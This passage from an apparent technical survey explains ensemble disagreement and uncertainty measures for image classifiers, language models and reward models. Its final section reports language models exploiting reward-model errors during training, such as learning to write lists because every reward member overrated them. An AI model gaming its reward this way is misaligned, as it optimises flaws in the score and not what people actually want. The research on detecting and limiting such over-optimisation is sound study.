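Weight decay cannot remove these differences, because r is not trained. The method assumes that the random networks differ where real ignorance would justify it, and by the right amount. Osband and colleagues left open which random functions are suitable.

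An epinet is a cheaper relative. It is a small network attached to a large one, with a random vector z as an additional input:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σᴸ(φ(x), z) + σᴾ(φ(x), z)

Here μ is the large network, φ(x) contains the input and the large network's last-layer features, σᴸ is trainable, and σᴾ is fixed and random. Each value of z gives a different prediction and so acts as an ensemble member.

Osband and colleagues evaluate epinets by their joint predictions, which cover several labels at once. If a picture could equally be a rabbit or a duck, each of the four possible pairs of labels from two independent annotators has a probability of 25%. If the picture clearly shows one of the two but the network has not learned which, the annotators will agree, so the two matching pairs should get 50% each. The prediction for a single label is 50:50 in both cases. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports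 that an epinet made better joint predictions on ImageNet than a 100-member ensemble, with fewer parameters in total than two of the ensemble's members.

This advantage did not carry over to detection. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) used the highest class probability to separate ImageNet-O from ordinary ImageNet pictures. The epinet did only slightly better than a random ranking, and ensembles of up to 30 networks did worse than the epinet. The score averages over z, so the test does not show whether the epinet's disagreement would have detected these pictures. Lu and colleagues conclude that the network needs a stronger prior to represent the possibility of unfamiliar inputs.

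### Members that repel each other

In *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021), D'Angelo and Fortuin train the members together and add a force that keeps them apart. They measure the similarity of two members with an RBF kernel, applied to the members' weights instead of to inputs:

k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² / h)

At each step, a member moves towards weights that fit the data better and away from weights similar to those of other members. The repulsion between two members weakens with distance. With h = 1, its strength is 0.86 when they are 0.7 apart and 0.07 when they are 2 apart.

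But members with different weights can still compute the same function, so *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (2024) applies the repulsion to the members' outputs on a batch of inputs. Repulsion on training inputs works against fitting the labels, while repulsion on other inputs requires guessing what novel inputs will look like. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists internal features and input gradients as other places to apply the repulsion.

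Members trained to repel each other can still be limited by the features they share. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) describes ensembles whose members share one frozen network and differ only in the last layer. Keeping the members' weights orthonormal (at right angles) raised a measure of weight diversity from 0.04 to 0.97, and the paper reports that MI then detected novel pictures. A second score, which used no labels, ranked house numbers as more typical than CIFAR-10 pictures when the shared network was 82% accurate (AUROC 0.223). With a 94% accurate network, the score's AUROC was 0.792.

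### Letting the weights spread

De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, blame low disagreement on habits such as weight decay and small random starting weights. These restrict the members to a small part of the set of networks that fit the data. Their remedy is to start from one trained network and make the distribution of weights around it as wide as the training loss allows:

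minimise E[training loss] − λ × (entropy of the weight distribution)

For a linear model with squared error, the best variance for weight k is λ / aₖ², where aₖ is the root mean square of feature k in the training data. The variance of the prediction at an input x is then

λ Σₖ (xₖ / aₖ)²

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the two features have typical sizes of 1 and 0.1. The variance is 0.02 at the typical input (1, 0.1), 0.25 at (5, 0) and 1.01 at (1, 1). The members of the earlier two-weight model all agreed on (5, 0). Spreading the weights more widely makes the members disagree there, but the fit is slightly worse because the average squared error rises by λ for each weight.

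A hidden unit that the training data barely activate acts like a small feature. Its outgoing weights can vary widely across the ensemble with little effect on the training loss, so the members' outputs will differ greatly on an unfamiliar input that activates the unit strongly. The method therefore depends on novel inputs activating units or combinations of units that familiar inputs rarely do. If an unfamiliar image of a dog had the same features as a familiar image of a truck, the ensemble would disagree no more about the dog than about the truck.

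A second version of the method handles correlated features. If two features always rise and fall together, their difference stays small even when the features themselves are large, so this version spreads the ensemble's weights more widely along that difference. In a linear model with centred data, the variance of the ensemble's predictions equals λ times the squared Mahalanobis distance of the input from the training mean, so disagreement ranks inputs exactly as a simple density-based detector would.

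This makes linear classifiers disagree on the input (−1, 1000), where ordinary ones were confidently wrong together. If both features have a typical size of 1 and λ is 0.01, the classifiers' lead of 7 has a standard deviation of about 100, so they split almost evenly. The drawback is that they would also split if the second feature were irrelevant to the label.

Weight entropy maximisation ranked in the top three in every configuration of a benchmark against more than thirty other methods. On the two-moons dataset, it was uncertain in the corners where deep ensembles were confident. *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* (2023) describes an earlier method from the same group, which trains separate members and penalises small weights instead of large ones. The weights grow only while the training loss stays below a threshold.

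### A search for each input

One can search for models that disagree about an input, rather than rely on a few ensemble members to disagree by chance. In *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) start from a trained reference network and, for each class, change its weights to make that class more probable for the input. A penalty applies if the loss on the training data exceeds the reference network's by more than a tolerance γ, and this penalty grows as the search continues. The final score averages the KL divergence between the reference prediction and the predictions of the models found, with more weight on models that fit the training data well.

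The two-weight model is trained on one example, the input (1, 0) with target 1. If the tolerance allows the squared error to rise by up to 0.01, w₁ can lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The prediction for (1, 0) can then change by at most 0.1, but the prediction for (0, 1) can take any value, because w₂ does not affect the training loss.

In a flexible network, this protection is weaker. Networks can memorise random labels, so a search may also be able to change the answer for one new but ordinary picture at almost no cost in training loss. In the ImageNet experiments, Schweighofer and colleagues changed only the last layer, which restricts this freedom. The AUROCs were:

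| Task | Entropy of reference network | Ensemble of last layers | Ensemble of whole networks | Adversarial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect ImageNet-O | 0.626 | 0.562 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| Detect ImageNet-A | 0.792 | 0.686 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Detect wrong predictions | 0.867 | 0.657 | 0.780 | 0.904 |

ImageNet-A contains pictures of known classes that ordinary networks misclassify. The ensemble of last layers and the adversarial models both vary the network's last layer, yet their results differ widely. Changing that layer could therefore produce the alternative predictions, but retraining it several times did not. On MNIST, the improvement over deep ensembles was small, for example from 0.924 to 0.937 with letters as the OOD data.

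### Costs in accuracy and computation

These methods place their computation at different stages:

| Method | Extra data | Training | For each new input | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | Unlabelled novel inputs | Full training of each member in turn | One pass per member | 91.2% instead of 92% on CIFAR-10 classes |
| DivDis | Unlabelled inputs from the new distribution | One network, about twice the cost per step | One pass | Large gain on the bird photographs |
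| Regularised disagreement | Unlabelled batch with some novel inputs | Up to ten epochs of fine-tuning per member | One pass per member | None if the original classifier still makes the predictions |
| Epinet | None | A small network on a frozen large one | One large pass and many small ones | Similar to the large network |
| Weight entropy | None | One spread per weight, after normal training | One pass per sample | Slightly worse fit, set by λ |
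| Adversarial models | Training data at prediction time | None beyond the reference network | One search per class | None, since the reference network makes the predictions |

Regularised disagreement needs little enough compute for the weekly hospital check, since the image experiments took about five minutes on two graphics processors. It is unsuitable when decisions cannot wait for a batch, or when outliers are so rare that a batch contains almost none.

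Schweighofer and colleagues calculate that running the adversarial search on all of ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A took less computation than training one more ensemble member. This advantage shrinks as the test set grows, because the search must be repeated for every input, whereas an ensemble member is trained only once.

Some recent work tries to reduce the computing resources an ensemble needs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) adds a disagreement objective to lightweight substitutes for an ensemble, which classify aerial images. For one architecture, this reduced FPR@95 with total entropy from 20.2% to 12.6% on one data set and from 17.5% to 11.2% on another. On the first data set, detection by MI came close to that of a five-member deep ensemble.

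### Disagreement about inputs the classifier gets right

Even when researchers can choose where ensemble members disagree, they may not know where the members should disagree. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested D-BAT and DivDis on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the training data, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so a network could classify the images using either half. The first member usually uses the digit, which is simpler.

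If zeros always come with trucks in the unlabelled images, a member that classifies by the digit and one that classifies by the vehicle disagree on every image. D-BAT rewards this disagreement. If the pairs are mixed evenly, the two members disagree on only half the images. D-BAT then favours a second member that always contradicts the digit-based one, while DivDis, which rewards independence, favours the one that uses the vehicle. Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mixture did not suit the method, and that using more than two members did not help. They did not measure detection, but anyone training a detector this way must also choose unlabelled data.

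Forced disagreement can also flag inputs that the classifier handles well. Țifrea and colleagues found that their method separated CIFAR-10 pictures with mild corruptions, such as noise or blur, from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary ensemble. It also distinguished CIFAR-10 from a newer collection designed to match it, with an AUROC of 0.76, or 0.91 when they trained the ensemble members from scratch. They note that a classifier may still be right about such pictures, so users may not want to flag them all.

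The method can also miss novel inputs. On one set of chest X-rays, the novel inputs showed diseases missing from the training data, which is the case Țifrea and colleagues designed the method to handle. The AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. They explain that members learn the false labels more slowly when novel inputs resemble familiar ones, so early stopping can end training before the members disagree. The method therefore responds to how easily a network can distinguish new inputs from familiar ones, and a blurred picture of a known class can be easier to distinguish than an X-ray of an unknown disease.

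## Does the measure work for language models and reward models?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token answers, too many to sum over as one can with ten image classes. Many of those answers also mean the same thing. Because pretraining a large model is expensive, ensemble members usually start from the same pretrained model, which removes much of the randomness that makes deep ensembles disagree.

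### Mutual information over whole texts

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, extended mutual information (MI) to sequences. The probability of a text y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = Πₗ p(yₗ | y₁, …, yₗ₋₁, x)

MI is still total entropy minus average entropy, but each "class" is now a complete text. To estimate it, pick a member at random, let it write a text, and compare the probability that this member gives the text with the ensemble's average probability. Over S such texts, where text yₛ has Lₛ tokens and comes from member m(s), the estimate is

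MI ≈ (1/S) Σₛ (1/Lₛ) ln[pₘ₍ₛ₎(yₛ | x) / p̄(yₛ | x)]

Dividing by Lₛ keeps long texts from scoring higher merely because they are long.

This requires generating separate texts from every member, whereas translation systems normally generate one set from the combined ensemble. An estimate that takes less compute uses those combined texts, computes ordinary MI at each token and averages, but it doesn't converge to the sequence-level value. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and at every position one gives the token "a" a probability of 0.99 while the other gives "b" 0.99. MI at each token is 0.637 nats, which adds up to 1.91 over three tokens. But a text cannot carry more than ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information about which of two members generated it, and the true value here is 0.691. The token-level estimate is too high because the first token nearly identifies the member, and the estimate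 counts that same information again at the second and third tokens.

Malinin and Gales also proposed reverse mutual information, the amount by which the pairwise KL measure exceeds MI. Texts generated by the ensemble are enough to estimate it correctly.

They trained ten English-to-German translation models separately and tested whether the scores could tell ordinary English news from other inputs. These are the AUROCs of the token-averaged versions:

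| Unfamiliar input | Total entropy | MI | Reverse MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed speech | 0.660 | 0.732 | 0.726 |
| English with shuffled tokens | 0.829 | 0.967 | 0.969 |
| French | 0.271 | 0.652 | 0.748 |
| German | 0.408 | 0.761 | 0.821 |

MI beats total entropy in every row, the reverse of most results on photographs. A sentence has many good translations, so total entropy is high even for familiar English. MI subtracts the average entropy, which removes much of that. On French and German inputs, the models copied the foreign text to the output with high confidence, so total entropy was lower than for English. Disagreement was less affected by this, and a sequence-level version of reverse MI reached 0.796 on French and 0.892 on German.

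In speech recognition, where there is only one correct transcript, the choice of score made little difference. When the task was to find bad translations rather than unfamiliar inputs, total entropy was clearly better than disagreement. On a scale where 0% is uninformative and 100% is perfect, the best version of total entropy scored 45.8% and the best disagreement measure scored 28.9%.

### Adapters on a shared model

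Ten separate models are affordable for translation but not for a large language model. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, give each member a low-rank adapter instead. The pretrained weights W* stay frozen, and member m learns two thin matrices whose product it adds to them:

Wₘ = W* + αBₘAₘ

where α is a fixed scale. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the shared weights take up 25 GB and each adapter about 30 MB. Turkoglu and colleagues' singular value ensembles are smaller still, adding about 0.2% to the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model for 16 members.

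Wang and colleagues worried, with good reason, that a shared starting point would reduce diversity. Aₘ starts random but Bₘ starts at zero, so all members compute the same function before training and, unlike separately initialised networks, have no initial differences to preserve. They diverge only through training, because their different Aₘ matrices and data order produce different updates.

Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, computed MI for five adapters on Mistral-7B. They used multiple-choice questions, which limit the output to a few letters and so avoid the problems of sequences and wording. An ensemble fine-tuned on common-sense questions had higher MI on exam questions in science and social science than on new common-sense questions, as a novelty detector should, though the scores overlapped considerably. An ensemble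 fine-tuned on the science questions had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that new science questions tended to get higher MI than questions from the other two sets.

Balabanov and Linander suggest that science questions are harder for the model to learn. The result also shows how unclear "in-distribution" is for a pretrained model, because the fine-tuning set is only a small and recent part of the text it was trained on.

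Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement sharing costs. They trained small text models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately on differently ordered data. If the models share a fraction f of their training, the fraction of disagreement lost is roughly

0.857 × f^0.445

Sharing half the training therefore loses about 63% of the disagreement, and sharing 90% loses about 82%. Adapters lose more. When members branched off five-eighths of the way through training, pairs of adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs in which all the weights continued to train. Combined with the formula, this implies that adapters keep about 8% to 15% of the disagreement between fully separate models. Low disagreement may still rank inputs well, but a threshold chosen for separate models would miss nearly all out-of-distribution inputs.

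Separately pretrained models give more encouraging results. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between such models rose on specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, in some cases to several times its level on ordinary text. Among the larger public models, disagreement also predicted errors in a model's next-token probabilities better than the model's own entropy did. They measured these errors against a fixed reference model, so they could not detect any error that it shares with the ensemble.

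### Several samples from one model are not an ensemble

Much work on language models involves asking one model the same question several times instead of training ensemble members. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the best-known version, semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one answer.

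Semantic entropy solves the problem that the same answer can be worded differently. But like the entropy of one ensemble member, it measures the spread of a single model's predictions, not disagreement between members. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) measures the two separately. It samples five answers from the same model for one score, and takes the most probable answer from each of five adapters for the other. Like a vote count, the adapter score ignores how confident each member is.

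The difference matters most for confident errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that five samples repeating the same wrong answer have a semantic entropy of zero. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested whether agreement among ten samples could separate correct from incorrect answers among those that models gave with at least 95% confidence. The AUROC was 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. This is a hard test, because answers chosen for their high confidence will hardly vary when resampled. Even so, the entropy of the final layer's predictions reached AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732 on the same task. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues more generally that most current methods measure how consistent a model is with itself, not whether it is correct.

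Grünefeld and colleagues try to estimate the missing disagreement from a single model. If every weight had the same small, independent uncertainty, the variance of a predicted probability would be approximately proportional to its squared gradient norm, ‖∇p‖², which takes one forward and one backward pass to compute. Combined with an estimate of the model's own uncertainty, this score predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, it performed near chance.

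A more direct solution is to use models that different companies have already trained. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, need only the text of the answers and a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each pair:

- own variation = 1 − mean similarity among the model's own answers
- disagreement = mean similarity among its own answers − mean similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

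If a model always answers "1912" and the others always give different years, its own variation is 0 and disagreement is 1. The sum of the two scores corresponds to total entropy. Unlike MI, this disagreement score can be negative. Suppose a model answers "1912" 60% of the time and "1913" otherwise, while the others always answer "1912". The average similarity is 0.52 among the model's own answers and 0.60 between its answers and the others', so disagreement is 0.52 − 0.60 = −0.08.

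Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, using the same total number of samples for each score. Adding disagreement between models to the variation among a model's own answers raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by 0.15 on questions that require several steps of reasoning and by 0.13 on translation. For GPT-4o, the AUROC on short factual questions rose from 0.59 to 0.70. Disagreement helped most when a model's own answers varied least, which is where resampling fails.

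For deciding which answers to withhold, disagreement alone did worse than the members' own variation on seven of the ten tasks, while the sum of the two did better than either on all ten. As with photographs, leaving out the members' own uncertainty discards useful evidence. These experiments concern wrong answers, so they don't show whether disagreement detects unfamiliar questions.

### Questions with several right answers

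Hamidieh and colleagues' score worked worst on summarisation, where models can write very different summaries that are all good. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, examined this problem for MI and for scores based on resampling. They define epistemic uncertainty as the error of the prediction p̄, measured against the true distribution of answers p*:

KL(p* ‖ p̄)

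If a question has one right answer, the error is −ln p̄(right answer). High MI then guarantees a large error, because MI cannot exceed total entropy, and a prediction with high total entropy cannot put much probability on any single answer. Low MI makes a small error likely if the models are usually accurate. Neither relationship holds when a question has several right answers.

One of their questions asks for an essential component of the "fire triangle". They estimate p* from how often the facts appear together in Wikipedia, which gives heat 35%, fuel 36% and oxygen 29%. Suppose three models each give one component 98% and the other two 1% each:

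| The models' preferred answers | MI | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, fuel and oxygen | 0.99 | 0.004 |
| Heat, heat and heat | 0 | 1.91 |

MI ranks the two cases in the wrong order. Tomov and colleagues also prove that no score calculated from a single prediction can avoid this problem, because any prediction has zero error under one possible true distribution over the answers and an error of at least ln K under another, where K is the number of answers.

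They built two test sets of this kind, MAQA* with 468 questions and AmbigQA* with 2,553, and computed MI over three different language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The scores below are the probability that a question with a larger error gets a higher uncertainty, so 0.5 is again chance. The ranges cover different versions of the models:

| Questions | MI across three models | Semantic entropy of single models |
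|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one right answer | 0.85–0.87 | 0.73–0.91 |
| MAQA* | 0.50–0.51 | 0.52–0.59 |
| AmbigQA* | 0.58–0.60 | 0.57–0.67 |

MI works well in the first row but is useless in the second. The uncertainty scores did worse as the right answers were spread more evenly, and on the most ambiguous questions, high uncertainty tended to go with a small error.

How much this matters depends on the definition of error. A model that always answers "heat" is right every time, yet it has an error of 1.91 nats because it never mentions fuel or oxygen. Someone who only wants to catch false answers has no reason to flag it. The result is more serious for a question such as which drug to take for type 2 diabetes, where ignoring the alternatives is a gap in knowledge. The result also means that high MI can't be read as ignorance when a question might have several answers.

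*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that when a question is vague, models tend to pick one interpretation and answer confidently, almost never asking what the user meant, so uncertainty scores stay low.

### Two numbers in a conversation

An assistant that talks to people can try to reduce its uncertainty as well as report it. In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that an aleatoric and an epistemic score are not enough for this setting, even apart from the contradictory definitions of the two terms. Asking the user can make an ambiguity reducible, as with the question about the museum's opening hours. Conversely, an apparent lack of knowledge may turn out to be irreducible if looking things up does not help.

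They propose research on three problems instead: recognising what the user has left unsaid, including what the task is; choosing follow-up questions to fill those gaps; and explaining the remaining uncertainty in words, including the possible options and what information would decide between them. They accept that numerical scores remain useful in some areas.

This is a strong objection to using MI alone to decide what an assistant does next. Suppose three models give three different opening times for "the museum". The answers may refer to different museums, or they may all be guesses about the same one. MI can be equally high in both cases, but the assistant should ask which museum the user means in the first case and check the museum's website in the second. A high score could still trigger the assistant to do something other than answer.

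### Reward models and the search for their mistakes

A reward model scores the responses of a language model. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The probability that response y₁ beats y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

where r is the score. As the language model improves its score, its responses drift away from those the reward model learned from, and any response that the reward model overrates becomes a target.

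This makes a missed novel input much more harmful than it is for a classifier that passively receives photographs. Suppose one response in 100 is bad but greatly overrated, and a detector catches 95% of these. Then only one response in 2,000 is overrated and undetected. But if the system generates 1,000 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one that the detector accepts, there is a 39% chance that they include at least one such response, which will probably be selected.

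Reward models output a number, so researchers usually measure their disagreement by the variance of the scores rather than by MI. The scores don't pass through a softmax, which would compress the differences between members, but they have no fixed zero point. Adding 5 to all of one member's scores doesn't change its preferences, which depend only on the differences between its scores, but it can increase the variance across the ensemble. Researchers therefore need to give the members' scores a common zero point before comparing them.

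A common use of the variance is to subtract it from the mean:

adjusted reward = mean score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose five ensemble members all score an ordinary response close to 2, but score a strange one 6, 5, 1, 0 and −1. The strange response has a higher mean, 2.2, but a variance of 7.76. With λ = 0.1, its adjusted reward is 2.2 − 0.1 × 7.76 ≈ 1.42, which is lower than the ordinary response's. If all five members scored the strange response 5, the penalty would be zero.

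In an early study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that ensemble disagreement correlated only weakly with error. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label worked no better than choosing at random. The ensemble members were versions of GPT-2 (at most 1.5 billion parameters) with different random initializations of the final layer and different resamples of the training data. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

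Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got much better results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, so they could see when a rising score stopped reflecting real improvement. They tested both the variance penalty and taking the lowest member's score. When the system picked the best of many sampled responses, these methods almost eliminated the decline in true quality and improved final performance by up to 70%, even with a quarter of the training labels corrupted. With reinforcement learning, the ensembles always reduced the decline, and they prevented it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. But the larger reward model was itself a neural network, and its preferences may be easier for other networks to learn than people's preferences.

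In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), reward models that performed about equally well on familiar data gave very different scores once the language model's responses had shifted, as a disagreement penalty requires. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat a single reward model. Neither kind fully stopped the language model from exploiting the reward models' errors. In one task, all the members overrated answers written as lists, so the language model learned to produce lists, and a disagreement penalty could not discourage this.

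Later methods responded to the compute that ensembles require and the similarity of their members. Zhai and colleagues (2023) built reward ensembles from adapters and added a training term that pushes the adapter matrices apart. They reported that penalising the resulting uncertainty reduced over-optimisation. In *WARM*, Ramé and colleagues (2024) instead made use of the similarity by averaging the weights of several reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Such models stay close enough for their average to function well. A language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than one member, but it provides no disagreement for flagging unfamiliar responses.
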